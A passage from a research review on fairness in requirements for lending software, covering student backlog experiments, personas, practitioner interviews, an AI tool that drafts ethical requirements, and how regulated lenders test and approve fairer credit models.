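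Only about a quarter of the fairness-aligned stories received top priority, and non-diverse pairs gave it more often than diverse pairs. It is hard to tell whether the students were only mildly concerned about fairness or rarely gave any story the top score, because the published results leave out the eight neutral stories that would have served as a baseline.

Magalhães and colleagues interpret the middle scores in a way that favours one group. They describe LGBTQ-diverse pairs who gave fairness-aligned stories a 2 or 3 as careful and thoughtful, but non-diverse pairs who gave fairness-risking stories the same scores as hesitant. These scores could as easily mean that the diverse pairs were reluctant to spend effort on fairness and that the non-diverse pairs wanted to hear more about a feature before discarding it.

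The paper also reports errors, meaning fairness-aligned stories that a pair rejected and fairness-risking stories that it gave top priority. LGBTQ-diverse pairs made an average of 2.15 errors in sixteen decisions, and non-diverse pairs made 2.29. Each decision counts as pro-fairness, an error or a middle score, so the averages for these three categories should add up to 16 in each group. They add up to 15.92 for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 16.08 for the others, but rounding can explain a discrepancy of only 0.02.

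Converting the averages back into counts gives 207 scores in the first group, which should have 208, and 225 in the second, which should have 224. One score seems to be in the wrong group. If the mistake is in the error counts, the corrected averages are 2.23 for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 2.21 for the non-diverse pairs, and the reported advantage disappears. The mistake may be elsewhere, but the evidence for an advantage is weak if one misplaced score could eliminate it.

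### The seven kinds of reason

The students gave their reasons in comments beside the stories and in a closing reflection on how they had decided. Two researchers coded these remarks independently and arrived at seven kinds of reason, which fit the four considerations introduced earlier quite well. Three kinds fall under fairness, one each under business value, technical feasibility and legal compliance, and one weighs fairness against business.

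*Inclusion* means wanting the system to work for people it might otherwise leave out. Pair 1 found it easiest to decide on stories that "directly affected gender and diversity issues". Inclusion is the reason behind the story about alternative data for customers with little credit history.

*Non-discrimination* means refusing a feature because it would disadvantage a group. Pair 23 wrote, "Discriminatory requirements of any kind were easy to deprioritize." Non-discrimination is the natural objection to flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods, but a pair must first notice that the flag discriminates.

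*Ethical considerations* are broader and cover features that seem wrong no matter whom they harm. Pair 18 "opted not to implement features that could be unethical". The LGBTQ-diverse pairs' rejection of exploitative loan practices also fits this category. An exploitative feature earns money from borrowers' distress, confusion or lack of alternatives, and it may do so equally in every group. The adverse impact ratio would not detect the problem in that case, so a team that tests only for gaps between groups also needs to weigh ethical considerations.

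*Project scope and value* is about what a feature contributes to the lender's goals. Pair 9, a non-diverse pair, put it most bluntly: "We made the decision prioritizing what maximizes profit." Taken literally, this means fairness matters only when unfairness costs money. Pair 6, which was LGBTQ-diverse, also considered profit, looking for features that would "reduce risks for the bank and also increase profit". The neighbourhood flag is explicitly meant to reduce the bank's risk.

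*Technical aspects* cover feasibility, complexity and fit with the rest of the system. Pair 3 preferred features that were "more critical to the system". This criterion tends to favour whatever the system already does, even though it sounds neutral. For example, document verification looks more critical to a loan system than a new data source for people with little credit history.

*Legal and compliance* reasons usually limit the other considerations. Pair 11 wanted the essential functions "without violating legally defined restrictions", and Pair 20 prioritized whatever banking regulations require. The quality of these reasons depends on how well the team knows the law. Undergraduates could hardly be expected to know, for instance, that the same neutral input can be lawful in a personal loan but unlawful in a mortgage.

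*Social-business balance* is the only kind of reason in which a pair acknowledges that social and business goals conflict. Pair 14 considered what "could generate profit and satisfy the user, while balancing humanitarian considerations". The students named what they weighed, but no remark in the paper indicates how much profit they would have given up.

Only LGBTQ-diverse pairs talked explicitly about inclusion, and only non-diverse pairs explicitly described balancing social and business aims. But Magalhães and colleagues do not count how many pairs gave each reason, and four of the 14 non-diverse pairs answered "prefer not to comment" when asked how they had decided. Because this left fewer remarks from non-diverse pairs, the lack of explicit talk about inclusion is weak evidence that they were not concerned about it.

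### Does a more diverse pair choose more fairly?

Magalhães and colleagues conclude that teams diverse in sexual orientation "demonstrated higher fairness awareness". Their data allow this but come nowhere near establishing it.

The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the sample too small, although the paper calls the difference in errors "not statistically significant". Whether chance could produce the gap in rejections, 5.23 against 4.29, depends on how much pairs differ from one another, which the published averages do not show. If the number of rejections had a standard deviation of two stories, a gap at least this large would turn up in nearly one comparison out of four even if orientation made no difference. With a standard deviation of one story, it would turn up in about two comparisons out of a hundred.

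The grouping is a deeper problem because the researchers assigned partners at random but could not assign sexual orientation, so the two groups may also have differed in gender, race, work experience or interest in the subject. The researchers had collected data on six traits and had not fixed a hypothesis in advance. Picking the trait that gives groups of equal size is much better than picking the one that gives the most striking result, but readers still see only one of several possible comparisons.

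Even a real difference might not be due to diversity. If LGBTQ students object more strongly to discriminatory features, a pair that includes one will reject more of those features simply because that student has a vote. To show that the mixture itself helps, a study would have to compare mixed pairs with pairs of two LGBTQ students as well as pairs of two heterosexual students. The students' own accounts of the one-hour exercise are weak evidence that it does help. LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about argument (Pair 20 "reached agreements through debate"), while non-diverse pairs tended to report that things had gone smoothly.

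A larger experiment on a different task found no such benefit in individuals. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. To test whether the models treated men and women differently, the researchers fed them pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. Most of the bias came from the training data, and the researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code.

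Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage in a mixed team. Prediction errors were similar within demographic groups, particularly among men. Averaging two men's models therefore kept their shared errors, while averaging a man's and a woman's models cancelled some of them and improved the predictions. This suggests that a team can benefit from members who make different mistakes, even if no member is fairer than the others. However, the gain came from averaging finished models, whereas a real team would have to combine its members' views through discussion. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, which also limits the result on minorities.

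Professionals who work in diverse teams believe the diversity helps. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One interviewee recalled that a deaf colleague had prompted the team to reconsider its assumptions about how people would interact with the product. Others mentioned algorithms that took men's experience as the default until someone on the team noticed.

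These are plausible accounts of how the effect could work, and they are more concrete than anything in the student experiment. They are also the answers one would expect from people asked about the role of diversity. The study had no homogeneous teams for comparison, and none of its four projects involved lending. Two of its three authors also worked on the student experiment, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence for the claim.

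### Personas and stakeholder maps

Magalhães and colleagues took the idea of including harmful features in a backlog from a randomised experiment reported in *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability by Encouraging Software Developers to Deprioritize Antisocial Features* (2025). Ayoola and three co-authors tested two ordinary design aids, personas and stakeholder maps, on 79 students. A persona is a short profile of an invented but realistic user, with a name, circumstances and goals. A stakeholder map is a diagram of the people and groups a system affects.

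The students ranked features for facial recognition software in a shopping mall. Some features would benefit people (prosocial), some would do harm (antisocial), and some were neutral. Each student was randomly assigned personas, a stakeholder map, both or neither, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the design aid caused it. The comparison by sexual orientation doesn't provide the same evidence of cause, because orientation was not randomly assigned.

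Personas cut by 58% the odds that a student would give an antisocial feature a higher priority. For example, if half of the students without a persona had ranked a feature above medium, about 30% of those with one would have done so. If 80% had done so without a persona, about 63% would have with one. The effect is large for a measure that takes so little effort, but many students would still favour the feature.

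Personas made no significant difference for prosocial features, and stakeholder maps had no significant effect at all. The interaction between the two was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that a map changes a persona's effect. With about 20 students in each of the four groups, it could easily have missed such a change, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size.

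A persona probably works where a map does not because it describes an individual affected by the software, whom user stories tend to leave out, while a map includes such people only as a category. For the neighbourhood flag, a map would have a box marked "applicants", while a persona might be a nurse with a steady income and no missed payments who loses a flat because the extra checks took three weeks. This explanation is a conjecture, since the experiment measured whether personas change priorities, not why.

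It would also explain why personas did little for the prosocial features, since a story about a helpful feature usually already mentions the person it helps. In both backlog experiments, the differences were clearest in how participants treated harmful features, while support for beneficial ones barely changed or changed in the opposite direction. A team that adopts personas can expect fewer harmful features, but there is no evidence yet that personas lead to more beneficial ones.

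The effect must also depend on which personas the team invents. The same team usually writes both the backlog and the personas, and personas of a busy loan officer and a prosperous borrower would not help the people the flag singles out.

*Putting a Face to the Issue* (2026) offers some evidence on working developers, though on a less demanding task. Open-source developers replied to users' problem reports, then could revise their replies after seeing a persona of the user. One who had told a user to "avoid the extra clicking" added a more sympathetic line. Another, who said "I don't buy the persona concept", still added a practical workaround. Five left their replies unchanged, two of them because they thought the reply already suited any user.

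One developer also said that personas could help set priorities by showing that one type of user was suffering from eight bugs while others had two, which is close to a fairness argument. But being kinder to a user takes a volunteer almost no effort, and people may improve their own text on a second look even without a persona. The study suggests that working developers respond to personas, but it does not show whether they would give up a profitable feature because of one.

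More abstract prompts seem to have less effect. Cowgill and colleagues gave some engineers a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The reminder made their predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Other engineers received the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative training data. Those who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

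*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no measurable effect on people's decisions. In the experiment, 63 students and 105 professional developers imagined joining a company as lead developer and chose between two courses of action in each of 11 ethical dilemmas. About half read that the company was built on the code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either the students or the professionals. Because the control group had also read about ethical standards, the experiment shows only that the code added nothing to a general appeal to ethics, not that such appeals are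 useless.

One result did resemble the persona effect. A dilemma about writing software that evades a test was similar to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleaner when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the case changed anyone's mind. A lender could easily test the idea on its own staff by attaching the Earnest settlement to a user story about a new input and comparing the scores with and without it.

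### From students to professionals

Nobody appears to have repeated either backlog experiment with professionals. Ayoola, who worked on both, lists no such study among her publications. Ayoola, Andrade and colleagues write in *Advancing Evidence-Based Social Sustainability in Software Engineering* (2026) that recruiting even a reasonable number of professionals for a laboratory study is "nearly impossible", because funders will not pay enough to attract them. They consider students a reasonable substitute in many cases. Where possible, they would mix undergraduates, graduate students and a smaller number of professionals, and check whether experience changes the result.

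Researchers can recruit professionals if they pay for them. For the code-of-ethics experiment, McNamara and colleagues paid a survey company $4,000, or about $38 each, for 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Ayoola and colleagues advise against recruiting online, since people may pretend to have skills they lack or let an AI tool do the work for them. That advice makes sense for tasks of an hour or more, and it is more pressing in 2026 than it was in 2018, but following it leaves the field with small groups of students for now.

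Students may refuse a feature more often than professionals would. In the counts published by McNamara and colleagues, 12 of the 63 students (19%) would write the test-evading software, compared with 42 of the 105 professionals (40%). A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, but experience need not be the cause, because the two samples also differ in age, how they were recruited and what they received for taking part. People with long careers may be more used to carrying out decisions they dislike, or they may just have been more candid on an anonymous form. Either way, students' refusal rates are a poor guide to how often a working team would refuse the same feature.

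The effect of a design aid may carry over from students to professionals better than the refusal rates do. The code of ethics failed in both groups, although they answered some of the dilemmas quite differently. So it would be reasonable to try personas in a lending team because of the student experiment, but not to predict from the loan experiment that the team will reject 54% or 65% of its unfair features.

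The closest experiment with finance professionals tested which applicants they chose, not how they ranked features. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. The researchers first had members of the public play borrowers in a trust game. Each borrower received a stake worth about €4.30, which was then tripled, and could return any amount of it to the lender. The bank staff later saw 12 pairs of these borrowers, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair to lend to. Their earnings depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

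Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned those using the generic model in advance that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants could override its advice in favour of applicants they preferred.

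In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. This finding rests on only 13 volunteers from the two professions, far fewer people than took part in the experiment, but it resembles Pair 9's rule more than Pair 23's. The bank staff also took home less money if they picked the wrong borrower, whereas students lost nothing by giving a profitable feature a score of 1.

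## How do working developers handle fairness when it competes with other goals?

A developer who insists on a fairer design may miss a deadline or annoy a client. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos asked 26 people who build or manage AI software how their teams handle such conflicts. The interviews averaged 45 minutes and covered projects in 23 countries. The researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn and did not mention fairness in the invitation, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

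The participants were general AI practitioners rather than lending specialists. Only three worked in finance or banking: a data scientist in Brazil, a software engineer in Canada, and an AI engineer in Sri Lanka who also worked in telecommunications. None of the quoted answers describes a loan model. Most participants worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, and the study does not cover large companies with their own ethics boards or compliance departments.

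### What the 26 practitioners reported

The table gives the main counts. A participant could give several answers or none, so some rows do not add up to 26.

| Topic | Number of participants |
|---|---|
| Meaning of fairness | Balanced, accurate data: 12; equal treatment by the model: 10; an ethical duty: 4 |
| Record of fairness requirements | Shared platforms such as Jira or Google Drive: 11; no official record: 10; dedicated documents: 4; logs: 3 |
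| Techniques for promoting fairness | None: 11; rebalancing the data: 7; methods applied to the model: 2; discussion of social effects: 1 |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | Fairness left out: 16; fairness negotiable: 6; fairness first: 4 |
| Fairness against promised functions | Functions first: 16; fairness first or equal: 5; fairness never considered: 3; depends on the function: 2 |

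Nearly half of the participants understood fairness as a matter of good data. This view can help developers identify real problems, as when an engineer in Ecuador reported that a model trained on American data kept making mistakes about Black people there. It can also produce odd fairness concerns. A data scientist who modelled customers' incomes was concerned that the team had too few examples of people earning over $10 million and had to treat them as outliers. For a lender, the bigger drawback is that good data does not determine what the software should do. A lender could train its model on perfectly balanced data and still send every applicant from a poor neighbourhood for extra checks.

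A few participants had no working idea of fairness. One said, "first time I hear about fairness", and another thought a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The interviewers explained the concept to those who did not know it, using favouritism towards the wealthy as an example, so some later answers reflect what participants had just learned.

Fairness concerns usually came from a client, a supervisor or the data. Ten participants said their teams gathered fairness requirements by talking to clients, managers or experts, and eleven said they came across them while cleaning and inspecting data. In the quoted answers, no participant mentioned asking the people the model would make decisions about.

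The three participants from finance described different approaches to documentation. In Brazil, a regulatory officer included fairness in an ethics approval document. The engineer in Canada pointed to a shared page that listed documentation for all the company's AI products, though that documentation may not have included a fairness requirement. In Sri Lanka, there were internal meetings but no documentation.

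Few teams measured fairness directly. The paper lists three participants who used explicit fairness measures in one table and two in another. The rest mostly relied on accuracy and similar scores or did not test for fairness systematically. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that is right about 95% of applicants could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up the other 5%.

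When fairness competed with performance, usability or a deadline, 16 of the 26 developers left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable. One of them would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, and another would ask the customer for more time. Four put fairness first, and two of these said they would extend a deadline for it if necessary.

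Good tools did not guarantee that fairness would come before deadlines. One data science manager with nine years' experience had planning templates that put fairness on the agenda, recorded everything in Jira and compared groups with Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit. Boufaied and colleagues still list this manager among those who put deadlines first. "Unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized," the manager said.

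Many participants worked on products that do not make decisions about people, such as remote sensing or wireless communication, so these figures do not show that 16 out of 26 lending teams would ignore fairness. The researcher who called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" had defined it as a model's ability to work equally well across regions and weather conditions. Fairness in that sense is much easier to postpone than fairness in who gets a loan. However, people tend to exaggerate their concern for fairness in interviews, so the participants may have neglected it more often than they admitted.

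Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of experience or regions, and inferred that the problem is industry-wide. But their sample was only 26 people across 23 countries, so they were unlikely to find such differences even if they existed.

### What practitioners publish

The same three researchers also examined what practitioners write about fairness. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) ran four web searches in July 2025, took the top 100 results from each and excluded academic work. They extracted 686 relevant passages from the resulting 65 blog posts, reports and technical articles.

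Of these passages, 202 were about how teams manage fairness requirements. The largest group, 55 passages, covered training models and reducing their bias. Another 31 covered monitoring, 30 covered data, and only 14 covered written requirements and policies. Authors seem to think about fairness mainly once a model exists, when the team has already decided what to build.

The publications give a more polished picture than the interviews. They most often define fairness as non-discrimination or as something that depends on context, whereas the interviewees talked mostly about data. They also discuss techniques for reducing bias at length, but 11 of the 26 interviewees used none. This is unsurprising, since people who publish articles on fairness know more about it than most, and company blogs are partly advertising.

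Both studies suggest that written requirements get little attention, but they are not independent evidence, because the same three people designed them and chose the categories. One of them, de Souza Santos, also worked on the lending backlog experiment. The publications also contain few passages on finance, 18 compared with 50 on healthcare.

### Three models at ING

*Multi-Level Fairness Framework* (Sethia, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports nine interviews about three models at the Dutch bank ING, including one for loan decisions, though a table in the thesis lists 11 people. In interviews planned to last about half an hour, Sethia asked participants to work through a case in which their own model turned out to be unfair.

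Responsibility was clearer than in most of the teams that Boufaied and colleagues studied. A domain expert told the model owner which fairness problems to expect. The model owner, who had requested the model and was in charge of its delivery, decided which problems mattered and what the model should do about them. The developer then had to implement those decisions.

But most of this communication was verbal, and developers wanted the model owner to define "fairness" concretely because the term was too broad to implement. Some participants also believed that leaving out a sensitive variable was enough, unaware that other variables could act as proxies for it.

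Sethia found that plain questions made people think harder about what would be fair, such as how many borrowers would fail to repay and how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The second question matters a great deal for fairness, but a bank cannot answer it from its own records because rejected applicants never had a loan to repay.

The thesis is a small and fairly old study. Two of Sethia's supervisors worked at ING, and the transcripts are confidential, so readers cannot check how Sethia interpreted them. The interviews took place before the EU adopted the AI Act and its top court ruled on credit scores, and the bank may well document more today.

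### Does legal compliance come first?

*Fairness in AI systems development* (Westerstrand, 2025) states that AI providers often treat legal compliance as their main ethical standard because breaking the law is so expensive. The claim is background to a philosophical analysis of the AI Act, and the paper does not measure it. Interviews by Boufaied and colleagues appear to contradict it, since performance, deadlines and promised functions took priority in most of the conflicts that participants described.

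Part of the contradiction comes from the interview questions. The interviewers asked how teams balance fairness against performance, usability, deadlines and functions, but asked nothing about the law, so compliance was unlikely to emerge as the top priority.

The two accounts are also compatible because the law can put fairness on a team's list of requirements without determining how much work the team does on it. For example, a developer of computer vision software in Canada said that a regulatory officer had prepared an ethics document that covered fairness, but the team measured only accuracy. "We didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off," the developer said.

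Westerstrand's claim is more plausible for lenders than for most of the 26 participants, because lenders face discrimination laws written for credit and examiners who can read their files. But a lender that puts compliance first still has choices to make. Westerstrand asks, for example, what should guide developers who have to pick one fairness measure over another.

### Why vague requirements lose

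Even in a well-meaning team, a vague fairness requirement is at a disadvantage against deadlines and accuracy targets, because everyone can see when the team misses those. If the team hasn't agreed what "fair" means, nobody can show that a model fails the requirement, so nobody has good grounds to delay its release. Nobody can estimate the work involved either, so the plan leaves no time for it, and anyone who raises fairness later seems to be asking for extra work.

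Vague requirements are also easy to meet on paper. For example, the participant who equated fairness with accuracy above 80% could have honestly marked a vague fairness requirement as met.

Written requirements matter more now that developers hand much of their coding to AI agents, which write and change software with little supervision. In the survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% said they compare an agent's code with the requirements, the most common way of reviewing it, while 38% rely on automated tests and 21% on another developer. About 69% agreed that people cannot keep up with agents by reading code line by line. A reviewer who works from the requirements will probably miss an unfair loan rule if the requirements don't mention fairness.

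Developers write fairness requirements down when they have something definite to ask for. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines the instruction files that developers give to coding agents. The fairness rules in these files are mostly about inclusion and cover keyboard navigation, screen readers, colour contrast and translated text. One file requires the code to pass an automated accessibility test. Published standards tell developers what an accessible page needs, and software can check much of it, but a team that wants fair loan decisions has to work out its own standard.

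Even a precise fairness requirement can be overridden by other goals, as the manager with the templates and the toolkit found. But to override it, someone has to decide openly to release a model that failed its test.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a loan system that must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". They plan a fill-in-the-blank template for writing better versions of such requirements, but they have not yet tested whether it helps. Suppose an American company offering personal loans tries to turn the example into something its developers can use.

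Taken literally, the sentence forbids the company to consider income or debts, which would make lending impossible. The team therefore needs one rule about the facts the system may use and another about its results. The first rule could be "The system may use an applicant's own income, debts and repayment record, but not the average income of the applicant's neighbourhood." A developer can check this in minutes by reading the list of inputs. It would exclude the neighbourhood flag, but not other proxies.

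The rule about results has to specify which groups to compare, because "applicants" includes everyone. Suppose the team compares Black applicants with White applicants. Making that choice takes little more than a meeting with a lawyer, but it leaves out every other group, including the poor applicants whom the original sentence seemed meant to protect. It could also hide a problem that affects only Black women. The team can add more groups, but each one needs enough data and its own test.

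The data will probably take the most work. The company has to estimate race from surnames and addresses, with some errors, and keep the estimates away from the model. The team must also decide which applications to include. Counting only completed ones misses people whom a knockout rule turned away at the start, as Earnest's green card rule did. Counting every application that someone started includes them, but still misses people who never saw an advertisement. A European team would also face what Ramadan and colleagues call a "legal conundrum". EU law requires audits for discrimination, but data protection rules mostly forbid collecting the sensitive data that an audit needs.

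The requirement now reads:

> The system must treat Black applicants as fairly as White applicants across all applications started in the past year, with race estimated from surname and address.

This still requires a way to measure fairness. The adverse impact ratio is the easiest measure to calculate, but it doesn't account for the price and size of loans or for differences in creditworthiness. A measure closer to most people's idea of fairness would compare how often the system refuses people from different groups who would have repaid. That question came up in the ING interviews, but lenders can't answer it from their records.

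Whether a program is judged fair can depend on how fairness is measured. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, had unequal error rates for Black and White defendants. The company that made it replied that the program was fair because its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

Next, the team needs a threshold. Suppose it requires a ratio of at least 0.80, which is only an example and does not guarantee that the model is lawful. Writing down a number costs nothing, but the company needs enough applicants to tell whether it has met it. If it approves 48% of 400 Black applicants and 60% of 1,600 White applicants, the ratio is exactly 0.80. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

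√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants. Here it is about 0.056, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.72 to 0.89. With ten times as many applicants, the interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.83. Errors in the race estimates add further uncertainty. A small lender may have to pool several years of applications, or its models will often pass or fail by luck. A fixed threshold also gives the team no reason to continue once it reaches 0.80, even if a slightly different model would reach 0.90.

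The team then has to decide when to test. It could run each new model on the past year's applications before releasing it. Once someone has written the script, each run takes little staff time, though a failure may delay a launch. This test does not cover what happens after the model's decision, for instance when loan officers override it. To check that, the team would have to repeat the calculation on final decisions every few months, which takes more staff time.

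Finally, the fairness requirement needs an owner who can stop a release. At ING, the model owner decided what fairness required and also had to deliver the model. This is quick, but it gives the decision to someone who has a reason to launch on time. A manager who is not judged by launch dates would be more independent, but would need time to understand each model.

The team should also rule out the easiest way to pass, an unlawful lower bar for one group. The complete requirement might read:

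> Before each release, the data science team runs the new model on all applications started in the past year, or a longer period if needed to include 4,000 Black applicants. Applicants turned away by an automatic rule count as refused. The approval rate of Black applicants must be at least 0.80 times that of White applicants, with race estimated from surname and address. The same cut-off applies to everyone. If the model fails, the team may release it only if the fair lending manager agrees and records the reasons.

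This is a much weaker commitment than the original sentence, but a developer can estimate the work and add it to the backlog, and a tester can show that a model has failed to meet it.

### AI tools that draft ethical requirements

Teams that lack the time for this work might let AI write a first draft of the requirements. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) tested a tool with four AI agents that all run on the same language model. One agent drafts requirements from a short description of the product, a second checks their wording and a third criticises them on ethical grounds. After at most two rounds of criticism, the fourth writes up the result.

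The researchers tried the tool on an app that translates Saudi sign language and a program that detects fake reviews in Arabic. For each product, they had already listed ethical requirements in an interview of about half an hour with someone who had worked on it. They compared the tool's drafts with these lists and with drafts that the same language model produced from a single prompt.

| Result | Four agents | Single prompt |
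|---|---|---|
| Interview requirements found, sign language app (out of 13) | 7 | 8 |
| Interview requirements found, fake review detector (out of 8) | 7 | 6 |
| Relevant requirements that only this method added, both products | 16 | 5 |

The paper concludes that the four agents found 81% of the interview requirements and the single prompt found 75%, but by its own counts both found 14 of 21, or 67%. The agents' advantage was in suggesting relevant requirements that neither the interviews nor the single prompt had produced, such as an incident response plan.

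Both methods missed some requirements that depended on knowing the project. For example, neither produced a requirement that people in the training videos sign a consent form, or that developers document their trade-offs between resources and video length.

This is thin evidence for a lender. Neither product involved credit, and the researchers analysed only one run for each, although results can vary between runs. The single prompt once produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing different kinds of veil, but not consistently when they repeated it. They also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was far behind the best models by the end of 2026, so a newer model might do better. Yamani and colleagues want people to review every draft, and they warn that a company could use such a tool merely to look ethical.

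Their tool was good at making requirements more specific. Sometimes it left a blank for people to fill in, such as a limit of "Z %" on the gap between groups. At other times it supplied a number itself, such as 72 hours for answering an appeal. The researchers had not specified when it should do each, and a team in a hurry could easily mistake a number the tool had made up for one somebody had thought about.

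## Who decides in a regulated lender whether a fairer model is worth its cost?

Regulated American lenders employ fair lending staff to check models for unfairness before they are used. These staff can test a model, object to it and propose a fairer one, but they usually cannot stop a launch. Executives on the business side decide whether the fairer model is worth its cost.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from interviews that Black and colleagues published in June 2026. These interviews are more directly relevant to lending than the accounts from students and general developers described so far.

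### The 35 interviews

Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people through professional networks, direct approaches and referrals from participants. Thirty-five people from dozens of organisations agreed to talk. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for outside firms such as vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were current or former regulators. Four people fitted two of these roles. Interviews lasted up to an hour, and the questions depended on the role. For example, the researchers asked engineers how they compare models, and lawyers what they thought disparate impact law required of their firm.

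The sample leaves out small lenders and state regulators. Participants said that business executives make the final decision, but the sample had no separate group of executives. The researchers warn that participants may have held back for legal reasons or to make a good impression. Most of the complaints about stubborn modellers come from lawyers, vendors and a former regulator, so the modellers' side is largely missing.

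The paper also seldom counts answers, so it shows what happens at some lenders but not how common it is. The question list for engineers included how often they had seen a fairer model replace the original, but the paper does not report this figure, which would be very useful.

The research took about two years, according to Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, a newsletter post by one of the co-authors. The interviews ended before the CFPB removed the effects test in 2026, so participants were describing lenders that expected federal examiners to ask about disparate impact.

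### From risk rating to launch

Staff first rate a new model's fair lending risk, which depends mainly on how directly the model affects consumers. Underwriting and pricing models get the fullest testing.

Reviewers then remove protected characteristics from the inputs, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, and measure how closely it tracks a protected characteristic. Many lenders record the results in the red, yellow and green lists described earlier.

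A high-risk model must also be tested for disparities. For approvals, lenders often use the adverse impact ratio (AIR). For outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates, they can use the standardised mean difference (SMD), the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants.

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) is a public report by the law firm Relman Colfax on a company whose AI software banks use to make consumer loans. The firm looked for alternative models only if the adverse impact ratio (AIR) was below 0.90 or the standardized mean difference (SMD) was above 0.30. Suppose a lender charges one group 22% on average and another 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The SMD is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, so this gap would not trigger a search for a fairer model, although the higher rate adds $200 a year in interest on a balance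 of $10,000.

Lenders choose their own fairness tests, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. One lawyer's institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. If the model does not widen the historical gap between groups, the institution considers the fair lending risk low. The calibrated model in the earlier two-group example would pass this test easily, even though its AIR was 0.50.

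If a model fails, staff look for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA). Most participants described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 to 2% of the original.

The business side then decides. One engineer described fair lending staff as legal advisers whose advice an executive may ignore. Company policy allows the executive to conclude that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) costs too much and launch the original model, but executives who do so "bet the entire legal risk" on that choice. Six other participants described a similar arrangement.

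This makes some sense, because the same executive answers for both the profit and the penalty. If a fairer model would cost $500,000 in profit, and the likely penalty for keeping the original is $2.5 million, the sum Earnest paid, an executive weighing only money would switch only if the chance of that penalty were more than one in five. But harm to applicants then affects the decision only through the chance that somebody detects it. If examinations became less frequent, the same executive could reach the opposite decision without changing their view of fairness.

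### How much performance may a fairer model lose?

The business side also decides which alternatives count as viable. According to Black and colleagues, lenders nearly always settle this case by case. Staff responsible for the model's soundness want to lose as little performance as possible, while fair lending staff would accept a small loss for a meaningfully smaller gap between groups. A vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life", and one engineer said the two sides have to "hash it out".

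The same vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. That is one more or one fewer ranking mistake per million pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, a difference 2,000 times as large was within the margin of error.

Another participant described modellers who had an original model with a KS of 0.50 and rejected alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40: "unless I get .5, it's not a viable alternative." A former regulator knew several companies that defended a "0 change" policy by pointing to their interest in profit, but was not sure this was a sufficient justification.

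Other lenders are more flexible. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), which compares two legal tests for unfair lending algorithms, lists three tolerances that recur in practice. Some lenders accept a loss of one or two percentage points, some accept any model within the original's confidence interval, and some accept any model that still beats an earlier version. The list draws partly on the interviews, and Emily Black worked on both papers, so it does not independently confirm the interview findings.

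The table applies such rules to the three alternatives, with KS values of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. The confidence interval and the earlier model's score are invented for illustration.

| Rule | KS 0.49 | KS 0.48 | KS 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Loss of up to 2% of the original KS | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
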